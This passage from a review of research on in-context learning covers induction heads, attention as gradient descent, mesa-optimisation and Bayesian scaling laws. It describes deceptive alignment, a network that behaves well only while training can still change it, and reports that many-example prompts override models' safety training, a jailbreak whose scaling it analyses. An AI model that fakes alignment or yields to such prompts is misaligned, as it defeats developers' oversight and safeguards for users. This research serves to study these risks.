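Academic theorists were more interested in how training produces induction heads than in how much induction heads explain. Aaditya Singh, Stephanie Chan and Felix Hill, who had worked on DeepMind's study of how bursty training data affects in-context learning, turned to the circuit itself in a 2024 paper they co-wrote on what has to go right for an induction head to form.

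Bietti and colleagues built an artificial language from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare. In each sequence, each of a few trigger letters is always followed by the same letter, which changes from one sequence to the next. A model can store the ordinary pairs in its weights but has to learn the trigger pairs from the context. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, a two-layer transformer predicted the letters after them with over 99% accuracy once the pairs had appeared in the context. A one-layer transformer got about 55%.

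To watch the circuit form, they treated each weight matrix as a memory that stores pairs of vectors:

W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ uᵢᵀ

Here uᵢ might stand for an input token and vⱼ for an output token. If the vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, as random vectors with many dimensions are, then vⱼᵀ W uᵢ ≈ αᵢⱼ, which measures how strongly the matrix W links i to j. The network learned the ordinary letter pairs first and formed the induction head later, working backwards from the output end. It learned what to output while its attention was still spread over the whole text, and only then learned where to attend.

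Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, proved a result about text in which each token depends on several earlier ones, perhaps those one and three places back. An ordinary induction head would match on the wrong history here. They showed that training a particular two-layer transformer converges to what they call a generalised induction head. The first attention layer copies the recent tokens to each position, and the MLP selects the ones that matter. The second attention layer then compares the selected tokens φ at each earlier position l with those at the current one, and gives position l a weight in proportion to

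exp(a · ⟨φₗ, φ_now⟩)

where a grows during training. The prediction is a weighted vote of what came next after similar histories. Statisticians call this kernel regression, and it is a smooth version of the nearest-neighbour method to which the 2022 argument from the mechanism appealed. With a single relevant earlier token, it reduces to the standard circuit.

Muşat and colleagues at ETH Zürich studied a model that takes a list of labeled items and must give the label of one of them. The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vectors, or 114,688 weights when D = 64. They proved that training moves the weights only within a 19-dimensional space, however large D is.

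The proof relies on the assumption that the items, labels and position markers have no preferred direction, so rotating them all leaves the data statistically the same. The average gradient must then also be unchanged by the rotation, and very few matrices have that property. Each block of weights has to be zero, a multiple of the identity matrix, or a combination of the identity and one other fixed matrix. This leaves 3 free multipliers in the first attention layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output. If the weights start at zero, they already have this form, and every training step preserves it.

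In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches, and the third sends that label to the output. Together they form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues froze the other 16 numbers at zero, the induction head formed slightly faster. For this reduced system, they proved that the three numbers always emerge in the same order and that the time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long.

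All this assumes zero starting weights, training on the whole data distribution at every step, no MLPs, and an architecture that keeps the layers' outputs separate instead of adding them together. Real language models satisfy none of these conditions. The square law is still a definite prediction about when the phase change should come. Olsson and colleagues had described the phase change but not derived it.

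More recent work shows that the induction head is one mechanism among several. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K different Markov chains, each defined by a table of probabilities for moving between ten states. When K is large, the network forms a statistical induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. This works even on chains the network has never seen. When K is small, the same architecture forms a different circuit. It combines evidence from the whole sequence into a vector that identifies the chain, then retrieves that chain's table from memory. At intermediate values of K, the network first generalises, then memorises as training continues.

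These two circuits look a lot like the mechanisms behind the generalising and memorising predictors of Wurgaft and colleagues, who did not examine the network's internals. The vector that identifies the chain also resembles a function vector, and it does roughly what Xie and colleagues supposed when they described a model inferring a hidden concept. Gibson and colleagues add that, in some architectures, the pooling circuit can also generalise to new chains, so the induction head isn't the only circuit that can. Their networks are tiny, but the results make it plausible that a large model uses both mechanisms, in proportions that vary with the task.

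Whether the theorists took a question from the safety labs or only a name differs from paper to paper. Chen and colleagues ask whether training converges and what each part of a transformer contributes. They could have asked both questions without knowing about induction heads, and could have called their answer kernel regression, so what they took from the labs is mostly a label and a familiar special case. Muşat and colleagues ask how induction heads emerge during training, and they test a hypothesis they attribute to Olsson and colleagues, that the drop in loss coincides with the head's appearance. Nobody could have asked that question without knowing about the circuit. Bietti and colleagues are closer to this case too, since they study how the mechanism develops. Gibson and colleagues took a question about memorising and generalising from academic work and answered it partly by tracing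 circuits.

The safety labs therefore supplied at least one research question, about how and when a specific circuit forms, and several university groups found it worth answering for its own sake. These groups studied the circuit and the sudden change in training, but did not take up the concern about learned optimisers that had helped to motivate Anthropic's study, though Bietti and colleagues and Muşat and colleagues do hope for more reliable AI systems.

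## Whether academia would have asked if transformers learn to optimise

The concern about learned optimisers that motivated Anthropic's study came from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risk from AI, supported the research. The paper coined the word "mesa-optimisation", and by 2023 researchers at Google and ETH Zürich were using it in papers about transformers. Whether transformers learn to optimise is the best candidate for a question about in-context learning that academics wouldn't have asked without safety research.

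Asking whether transformers learn to optimise can mean asking whether a trained network runs a learning algorithm of its own, or whether it pursues a goal of its own. Academics had been studying networks that learn to learn since the 1980s, so safety research could have contributed only the question about goals.

### What makes a network an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through a set of possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimiser. Ordinary training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights for ones that give a low loss. If the trained network also runs such a search, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective guiding its search is its mesa-objective.

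Programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which from its training record. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things would skilfully go to the wrong place. They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a capable network works out which behaviour training rewards and behaves that way only while training can still change it.

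They also gave a rough argument about when mesa-optimisers should appear. Suppose that training can supply P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of candidates, and that there are N situations that each need different behaviour. Producing a network that can do x bits of optimisation for itself uses up f(x) bits of the training. The total for each situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

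Training effort has to be shared among the N situations, but the network's own effort counts in full in each one. An extra bit of effort by the network is therefore worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than N bits of training effort to produce. If it takes 50, storing the answers is better for 10 situations, and training a network to work them out is better for 10,000. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and they expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

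A language model has to predict a huge variety of documents, so by this argument it should do some of the optimisation while it reads the prompt. In-context learning looks like an example, because the model improves as if it were training, even though its weights are fixed. The regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues also fit the argument, since their transformers went from relying on memorised functions to using a general method as the number of training functions grew.

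Olsson and colleagues gave the possibility that transformers learn to optimise as one reason to study in-context learning. They reported in a single sentence of their discussion that they saw no evidence of mesa-optimisers, but none of their six arguments involved searching for one. Induction heads seemed to account for most of the in-context learning in their small models, which left little for an optimiser to explain. This reasoning works only if an induction head isn't itself a kind of optimiser, and other researchers soon suggested that it was.

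### Meta-learning

In meta-learning, researchers train a network on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Training changes the weights slowly, but the network adapts to each new task much faster. The literature goes back to 1987 and includes 2001 work by Hochreiter and colleagues that researchers on in-context learning cite as a forerunner.

Hubinger and colleagues knew this work and discussed *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, a 2016 paper in which Wang and colleagues argued that their network must have its own internal learning procedure, since it could solve very varied problems without retraining. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that research of this kind seemed "the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research". So by their own account, academics had probably come close to building a mesa-optimiser three years before safety researchers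 named it. Wang and colleagues were trying to produce an inner learning procedure, while Hubinger and colleagues asked when one would appear unintentionally and what its objective would be.

Even the idea of an unintended learning procedure wasn't unique to them. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), a DeepMind report from a month earlier, connects meta-learning with Bayesian statistics and discusses how meta-learned solutions can emerge spontaneously when a network trains on a single task.

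The following year, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained agents with ideal Bayesian ones on prediction problems and on "bandit" problems, in which the agent chooses between gambles with unknown odds. The two kinds of agent behaved alike and had a similar computational structure, in that one could approximately simulate the other. DeepMind researchers therefore had a Bayesian account of learning with fixed weights, and some evidence about the internal computation, a year before Xie and colleagues published their theory of in-context learning.

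The DeepMind work is hard to credit to either side. Vladimir Mikulik co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the earlier paper that introduced mesa-optimisation, but the 2020 abstract gives ordinary scientific reasons for the work, chiefly to test an explanation of why meta-learning performs so well. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), which starts from the same result, lists "AI safety" among its keywords and mentions safety-critical situations as a reason to make agents wary of what they don't know. The 2020 paper's stated motive is academic, but the paper is poor evidence of what people with no interest in AI risk would have done. The earlier work by Hochreiter, Wang and their colleagues is better evidence, because it came before the mesa-optimisation paper.

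### How attention can carry out a step of gradient descent

In late 2022, three groups linked in-context learning to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly changes a model's weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) presents the simplest version of the link.

Suppose a prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) followed by a new x, and the task is to predict the new y with a formula y = wx. The loss on the examples is

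L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its slope at a starting weight w₀ is (1/N) Σ (w₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. Gradient descent with step size η subtracts η times the slope. Starting from w₀ = 0, one step gives

w₁ = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

so the prediction for the new x is

w₁x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

Now consider an attention head. An ordinary head passes its scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Von Oswald and colleagues left that function out, which gives "linear attention". The output of a linear head is

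Σ vᵢ(kᵢq)

where q and kᵢ are the query and key described earlier, and vᵢ is the value, the information that the head copies from position i. If the head's weights make q = x, kᵢ = xᵢ and vᵢ = (η/N)yᵢ, the two formulas are identical. The head makes the prediction that a linear model would make after one step of training on the examples, although none of the transformer's own weights has changed. For a starting weight other than zero, the value becomes (η/N)(yᵢ − w₀xᵢ), and the head adds its output to the initial prediction w₀x.

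With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, the slope at w = 0 is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2)/2 = −5, so the new weight is 0.4 × 5 = 2 and the prediction at x = 3 is 6. The attention head produces the same prediction without calculating the weight 2 as a separate number. Its scores for the two examples are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, its values are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and its output is 3 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.

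Von Oswald and colleagues built on academic work. In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed "fast weights", which change as a network reads its input, and in 2021 Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention is equivalent to them.

### Whether training finds this solution

A transformer can run many algorithms if someone chooses its weights by hand. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that training won't necessarily find those weights.

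Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by training a single layer of linear attention on random linear problems with ten inputs and ten examples each. Its loss matched that of one step of gradient descent, and its predictions were almost the same. Averaging the trained weights with their hand-built ones didn't change the loss. The two losses also matched on inputs from a different range than in training, where unrelated methods would probably have differed. This is convincing evidence that training finds gradient descent in this very simple network.

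With several layers, the trained networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also corrected for the curvature of the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proves that an ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers can perform one step of gradient descent on a single example. A somewhat wider one can instead update the exact ridge-regression solution, one example at a time. The paper also compares textbook methods with a 16-layer transformer trained on problems with eight inputs and no noise. The transformer's predictions closely matched those of ordinary least squares and were much further from those of a single step of gradient descent. It could still have been using gradient descent,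 since 16 layers leave room for many steps, and enough steps reach the least-squares answer too. Shallower networks and noisier data gave predictions closer to other standard methods.

They also found preliminary evidence inside the network. They could decode the weights of the linear formula that the examples implied using the network's late layers, as one would expect if the network had fitted such a formula.

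The third group, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), worked with real language models. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* used the same algebra in reverse. Gradient descent changes a layer by adding one term for each training example, so applying the changed layer to a new input is like attending to those examples. The paper described in-context learning as "implicit finetuning" and reported that it resembled explicit fine-tuning in several ways on real tasks.

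The algebraic resemblance between linear attention and gradient descent is interesting but proves little on its own. Whatever its keys and values are, a linear attention head makes the change Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ, which is exactly one gradient step on the loss −Σ vᵢᵀWkᵢ. So linear attention always amounts to gradient descent on some loss. Calling it gradient descent is informative only when someone identifies the loss and shows that reducing it would solve the task, as von Oswald and colleagues did for regression.

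### Whether an induction head is an optimiser

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues suggested that an induction head could be a special case of learning by gradient descent. If so, Olsson and colleagues had been studying a mesa-optimiser, though they reported seeing no evidence of one.

A second paper drew a clearer distinction. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. The items were lists of numbers, and in the simplest case each sequence followed the rule

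sₜ₊₁ = W sₜ + noise

with a new random matrix W each time. The network couldn't memorise W, so it had to estimate it from the sequence so far. The hypothesis was that it forms an estimate Φ by reducing

Lₜ(Φ) = Σ ½‖sⱼ₊₁ − Φsⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the steps it has already seen. To do this, the network needs each item together with the one before it. The first attention layer did learn to bring neighbouring items together, much as the previous-token head does in the induction circuit.

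The two accounts differ on what the later layers do. An induction head averages what followed similar earlier items, so given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), its output for x = 3 must lie between 2 and 4. A network that fits a straight line outputs 6. An induction head also needs the softmax function to pick out a close match, because softmax can put nearly all the weight on one position. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced single softmax layers with linear layers trained to imitate them. When the items contained enough numbers, replacing a layer from the second onwards made almost no difference, so those layers weren't working as induction heads.

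They had other evidence for the line-fitting account. As sequences got longer, the error of a seven-layer transformer fell almost exactly as the error of seven steps of their proposed algorithm did. They had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the network. In networks with only linear attention, they could replace the 3,200 weights of each head with a formula containing 16 numbers and lose hardly any accuracy.

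So the same first step can lead to different mechanisms, and the training data seem to influence which one develops. Fitting a linear rule helps predict these sequences, while copying helps predict names in a novel, and the language models that Olsson and colleagues studied did copy. Their negative result is still reasonable if "optimiser" means something that fits a model to the prompt, but it applies mainly to the small models where induction heads explained most of the in-context learning.

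### What the critics dispute

Like Garg and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers specifically to learn from examples. So did von Oswald and colleagues in their first paper, and they concede in their second that this training forces in-context learning. The sequence experiments avoid that problem but still use artificial data. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) raises the question for pretrained models, and regression experiments can't settle it.

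The order of the examples is one reason for doubt. A gradient step on all the examples at once sums one term per example, so their order can't affect the result. But GPT-3's accuracy depends a good deal on order, as Xie and colleagues noted. A language model might instead process the examples one at a time, with later ones counting for more, but that is a different algorithm and needs its own evidence.

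A single layer also has to use the same step size for every prompt, because the step size is part of the trained weights. In the worked example, a step of 0.4 gave the exact answer only because it suited those inputs. If the second example is (3, 6) instead of (2, 4), the points still lie on y = 2x, but one step now gives a weight of 4. Second-order methods avoid this by dividing the slope by the curvature of the loss, which here is the average of xᵢ².

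| Examples in the prompt | Curvature | Gradient step of 0.4, prediction at x = 3 | Second-order step, prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 2.5 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 2), (3, 6) | 5 | 12 | 6 |

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a method of this second kind rather than gradient descent. It also mentions a later proof that gradient descent minimises the training loss for a single layer of linear attention, so the disagreement is about deeper networks, and even there it is narrower than it sounds. In the multi-layer algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2023, most layers approximate a correction for curvature, and a single gradient step follows. Both sides think a deep enough transformer ends up close to least squares on linear data, but they disagree about the name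 and details of the algorithm it uses.

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with ordinary softmax attention may learn to classify by "kernel" gradient descent, which replaces the simple product of xᵢ and x with a more flexible measure of similarity.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, treat the context as if it changed the network's weights. In a simplified regression setting, they show that this implied change is exactly one gradient step on all the examples. In general, though, anyone can describe the effect of context on a linear layer as a change of weights. If the context changes the layer's input from a to b, then

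W b = W′a, where W′ = W + W(b − a)aᵀ/‖a‖²

For instance, if a layer multiplies its input by 2 and the context changes that input from 3 to 4, the output is 8. The output would also be 8 if the input had stayed at 3 and the weight had changed to 8/3. This equivalence holds even if the context is nonsense, so redescribing context as a weight change doesn't show that the model has learned anything useful from it. The simplified setting is more informative because the loss there is the ordinary squared error. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) has since extended this approach.

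No single account had displaced the others by 2026. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, cites Dai and colleagues alongside the Bayesian theories of Xie and colleagues and, more recently, Wurgaft and colleagues. The gradient-descent account is well supported for small networks trained on linear problems but is still a hypothesis for language models trained on ordinary text.

### Learning algorithms and goals

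Von Oswald and colleagues took the term "mesa-optimisation" from the safety paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Their 2022 paper cites it as the source, and their 2023 paper introduces the term with the words "Following the terminology of Hubinger et al." They also present their 2023 results as a concrete toy model of what the safety paper had described in theory.

Neither the abstract nor the discussion of the 2023 paper mentions the worry that came with the term "mesa-optimisation", the danger of a network with the wrong objective. The abstract gives two uses for the findings, explaining in-context learning and designing better transformer layers, and the discussion goes on to neuroscience and theories of intelligence.

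These networks may not even be mesa-optimisers in the original sense. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers because they search through possible parameters, and a network that improves an estimate over seven layers arguably does that. But a single attention layer only computes a weighted sum, without comparing candidates or separately representing an objective. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that "optimizer" had no general, precise definition, and that they were assuming that a system which searches will have a coherent objective.

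Even if the networks do qualify, their inner objective is to predict the numbers in the prompt accurately, which is almost exactly what they were trained to do. The layer that outputs 12 instead of 6 is doing the right task badly. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about systems that competently pursue the wrong objective, like the agent that heads for red objects. Studying that failure would require a network whose inner objective could differ from the training objective, and a situation in which the two call for different behaviour, but linear regression offers little opportunity for either.

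The sequence experiments did produce one small mismatch, in which an inner procedure that suited the training data was partly wrong for a new task. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained networks regression prompts of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, which had not appeared in training. The networks learned from the examples, but they had been trained to link every item to the next, so they also tried to predict x₂ from y₁. The two are unrelated, and this made their answers worse. The result falls far short of showing a network with its own aims, and von Oswald and colleagues treated it as an inefficiency, which they reduced by adding a trained separator between the examples.

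Even without Hubinger and colleagues, academics would almost certainly have asked whether transformers run a learning algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues came to the question from meta-learning and from academic work on which functions a transformer can learn in context. Von Oswald and colleagues had the mathematics from work on fast weights, and in 2022 they presented "mesa-optimization" as a recent name for an idea they had already described in terms of meta-learning. The name may have encouraged them to look for an inner objective as well as an inner algorithm, but we can't tell from the papers whether it did.

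The question about goals is more likely to have come only from safety research. In the academic work on in-context learning discussed here, Raventós and colleagues came closest to asking it when they remarked that a learning algorithm nobody built in is potentially harmful, but even they were concerned with the algorithm and not with what it might aim at. Safety researchers who studied in-context learning hadn't got much further. Olsson and colleagues checked for an optimiser but saw none, so they had no inner goal to examine.

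## What the safety study of many-example prompts added

In early 2023, language models could typically take in about 4,000 tokens at once. About a year later, some could take in a million, which made prompts with hundreds of examples practical. Anil and colleagues at Anthropic reported in April 2024 that enough examples in a prompt can override a model's safety training. The effect grows with the number of examples, following the same kind of power law as in-context learning on harmless tasks. Training the models further to prevent this increased the number of examples needed but did not eliminate the effect.

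That second result raises the question of whether training a model out of a habit removes the habit or only makes the model less likely to start with it. On the Bayesian account, in which a model infers from the prompt which task it faces, training could have erased the task or only lowered its prior probability. Examples in the prompt can make up for a low prior, but if the task is gone, the model would have to learn it again from the prompt alone.

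### Starting level and rate

Suppose a developer trains a model to sort customers' messages under "billing", "delivery" and "returns", and a user's prompt shows messages sorted under "A", "B" and "C" instead. If the model's loss on the right letter follows a power law in the number of examples n, then

loss = C n^(−a)

C is the loss after one example. The exponent a measures the rate of learning, since each doubling of n multiplies the loss by 2^(−a).

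| Examples | C = 2, a = 0.5 | C = 4, a = 0.5 | C = 2, a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 256 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With C = 2 and a = 0.5, the loss reaches 0.5 (a probability of about 61% for the right letter) at 16 examples. If the developer trains the model harder to use the original names and this doubles C, the model needs 64 examples to reach the same loss. Taking logarithms gives ln(loss) = ln C − a ln n, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Changing C moves the line up or down, and changing a tilts it.

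Anil and colleagues found that further training raised the number of examples needed but "kept the same scaling laws". In the formula, C rose and a stayed the same. A fourfold increase in the examples needed might be enough if prompts were short, but the longest context windows had just grown about 250-fold. Training that lowered a would do more. Halving a in the example would raise the number of examples needed to reach the same loss to 256, and at a = 0 further examples would have no effect.

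The power law itself wasn't new. Kaplan and colleagues had found one in 2020 for the loss at each position in a text. In February 2024, two months before Anthropic's study, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, described another. They gave Llama 2 long series of numbers from simulated physical systems and compared its predictions with the true rules. One system was a population model,

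xₜ₊₁ = r xₜ(1 − xₜ)

with r = 3.9, which makes it chaotic, and with a little random noise added. The model's error fell roughly as a power law in the length of the series. Two kinds of random walk were exceptions, which the researchers put down to the fact that such walks never settle into a stable distribution. The group worked at Cornell University and Imperial College London with money from the US Office of Naval Research, and gave no safety reason for the work. What Anil and colleagues added was the discovery that behaviour a developer has trained against comes back along a curve of the same kind.

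### Long prompts on ordinary tasks

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied long prompts for a different reason. They wanted to see how Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process a million tokens, would perform with as many as 8,192 examples. They call the Anthropic study "concurrent", so it can't have been their reason for starting.

Gemini got better at translation, planning, summarising and several kinds of reasoning when its prompt included more examples. With 997 sentence pairs in the prompt, it translated from English into Bemba almost as well as a version fine-tuned on the same pairs (47.2 against 47.7 on a standard score). The gap was wider for translation into Kurdish, where the prompted model scored 44 and the fine-tuned version scored 46.5.

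Earlier academic work by Kossen and colleagues had suggested that in-context learning has trouble undoing what a model learned in pretraining. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether this was only because the prompts had been short. In their most relevant experiment, they took sentences from financial news, each labelled negative, neutral or positive, and rotated the labels, so that a negative sentence counted as "neutral", a neutral one as "positive" and a positive one as "negative". With few examples the model did much worse than with the normal labels, but with many it came close to its normal accuracy. As examples were added, the model's confidence in its answers first dropped and then rose sharply, as one might expect if the examples had to overcome an old association before the model could learn a new one.

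DeepMind researchers found independently, on a harmless task, that many examples can override what a model has learned. Their experiment also suggests caution in interpreting the Anthropic result. Gemini is unlikely to have seen much text in which "positive" means neutral, so it may well have learned the rotated labels from the prompt. If so, a model that adopts a behaviour after many examples needn't have had that behaviour hidden in it beforehand.

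Agarwal and colleagues did respond to one part of the Anthropic study, its use of loss to measure learning. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, Gemini's success rate fell once the prompt had more than about 125 worked solutions, but the loss did not rise correspondingly. Prompts with human-written solutions also gave a lower loss than prompts with solutions the model had written, although the model's solutions often led to better answers. This is probably because a problem has many correct solutions, and the loss measures the probability of only one. The power law is therefore most useful for tasks like the customer messages, where there is a single right label and a lower loss means the model is more likely to give it.

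Other research on ordinary tasks limits the law further. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), accuracy kept rising past 2,000 examples. It barely fell when each example could attend only to its neighbours, as long as the final question could attend to all of them. This suggests that the gains come mostly from finding relevant examples and less from working something out from the whole set. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) tested 12 models on the two kinds of task separately. The best models did well up to 64,000 tokens on tasks where finding similar examples was enough, but many models got much worse at only 16,000 tokens on tasks that required understanding all the examples.

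The models of 2025 barely learned from long prompts when the examples were tables of data. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reported that going from 8 examples to 512 improved o3-mini's accuracy by about 1.8% and GPT-5-mini's by about 4.7%. The paper's own model gained more than 15% after continued pretraining for this purpose. So training can raise the rate at which a model learns from examples, which makes it more interesting that Anthropic's further training seems not to have lowered it.

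### A lower prior or lost knowledge

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and two colleagues, all at Stanford, made the question about training testable. They assumed that the model chooses between tasks by Bayesian inference and worked out the learning curve this would produce.

Take two tasks, the one the examples show (+) and the one the model does by default (−), with priors ρ₊ and ρ₋. Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities that each task gives to the label shown in an example. If the examples are independent and equally informative, task + gives n of them a probability of P₊ⁿ. Multiplying by the priors and averaging the two predictions gives

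p(n) = (ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn))

for the probability of the demonstrated label after n examples. Arora and colleagues added the number K, which measures how much the model gets out of each example.

If P₊ = 0.8, P₋ = 0.4 and K = 1, each example doubles the odds of the demonstrated task. If those odds start at 1 to 16, the two tasks are equally likely after four examples. Training against the demonstrated task could change this in several ways.

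| What the training changes | Examples until the tasks are equally likely | Probability of the demonstrated label after very many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.8 |
| Prior odds fall to 1 to 256 | 8 | 0.8 |
| K falls to 0.5 | 8 | 0.8 |
| P₊ falls to 0.5 | 13 | 0.5 |

Only the last change affects the model's knowledge of the task, and it is the only one that a long enough prompt can't fully undo. The Bayesian law and the power law also predict different delays. Under the Bayesian law, lowering the prior odds by a factor of 16 always adds four examples here, however many the model needed before, whereas doubling C in the power law multiplies the number needed. If the Bayesian law is right, a developer who only lowers the prior gains less on tasks that already need many examples than the power law would suggest.

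Arora and colleagues tested four laws on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and on small transformers trained on GINC, an artificial language created by Xie and colleagues. The table gives errors as fractions of the average probability.

| Law | Small models, predicting the last 95% of the curve from the first 5% | Gemma and Llama, fitted to the whole curve |
|---|---|---|
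| Bayesian | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Logistic | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Power law that levels off at both ends | 0.114 | 0.164 |

In the small models, the Bayesian law was clearly the best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning. It also correctly recovered roughly equal priors for the five concepts in GINC, which the researchers had sampled equally. For the real models, the laws perform about equally well, and Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian. They also criticise Anil and colleagues' theoretical argument for the power law. A plain power law gives an infinite loss at zero examples, which can't be right, and laws that level off at both ends fitted real models slightly better.

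They then fine-tuned the small models on one of the five concepts. A little of this training moved the prior sharply towards that concept and left the models' knowledge of the others mostly intact, but heavier training also damaged that knowledge. Larger models needed more training to move the prior. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, reduced the models' knowledge even of the concept it was supposed to favour. It also changed the shape of the curves so much that every law fitted them worse.

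Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training to follow instructions. The trained version started with lower priors for undesirable behaviours, but with enough examples both versions followed the prompt. The researchers concluded that this kind of training "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge". That seems too strong, because it rests on one pair of models and on estimating the prior from a formula that fits no better than formulas without a prior. Their own small models lost knowledge when the training was heavy enough, and they suggest that instruction training may appear to leave knowledge intact only because it uses so little computing compared with pretraining.

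Anthropic's study was part of their reason for doing this. They give several uses for a law of in-context learning, some purely practical, such as deciding whether a longer prompt is worth the cost. But they introduce the fine-tuning experiments by saying that the brittleness Anil and colleagues had found "raises the question" of whether training changes a model's priors or its knowledge. The mathematics came from Xie and colleagues.

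### Belief from context and from steering

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues relied more heavily on the safety study. They repeated one of its experiments, reused some of its data and proposed using their formula to predict when examples will override a model's default. They came from Harvard, Stanford, NTT Research and Goodfire, an interpretability company. One of them, Noah Goodman of Stanford, had also worked with Arora.

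Activation steering means adding a vector to a model's internal state to push its behaviour in some direction. One way to find the vector is to average the model's internal states over two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Bigelow and colleagues proposed that steering changes the prior, while examples in the prompt supply evidence. With N examples and a steering strength of m,

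log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour = b + s·m + γN^(1−α)

where b stands for the prior, s for the effect of steering and γ for the strength of the evidence. The exponent 1 − α is below one, so each new example counts for less than the one before, an idea they took from the work of Wurgaft and colleagues on small transformers. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, at

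N* = (−(b + s·m)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With b = −4, γ = 1, 1 − α = 0.5 and no steering, the switch comes at 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds brings it forward to 4. If training had lowered b to −8, the switch would come at 64, as in the earlier example with C = 4. Halving γ while b stays at −4 would also move it to 64, so one has to measure the whole curve, not just count the examples up to the switch, to tell whether training lowered the prior or weakened the evidence.

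Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and outlook, including one about whether life has no meaning. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities and at 0.97 with the number of examples at which its answers switched. They got similar results with the rotated sentiment labels of Agarwal and colleagues and with harmless traits such as an interest in science or music.

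These fits are very good for a formula with four free numbers, but they are fits to averages over many prompts, and every behaviour had only two options. Steering worked in just one or a few layers, broke down at high strengths and had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini. Calling the steering term a "prior" is partly a choice of words, because anything that shifts the log-odds equally for every prompt would look the same in the formula. Bigelow and colleagues provide a method for separating b from γ, but they didn't compare a model before and after training, so they don't show whether training changes b or γ.

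More recent evidence on that point is mixed. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on smooth mathematical functions and found that this reduced their error on new smooth functions, however many examples the prompt contained. Fine-tuning on worked examples also tended to make the models worse at rough, jagged functions. Both results are consistent with the models' prior shifting towards smoothness.

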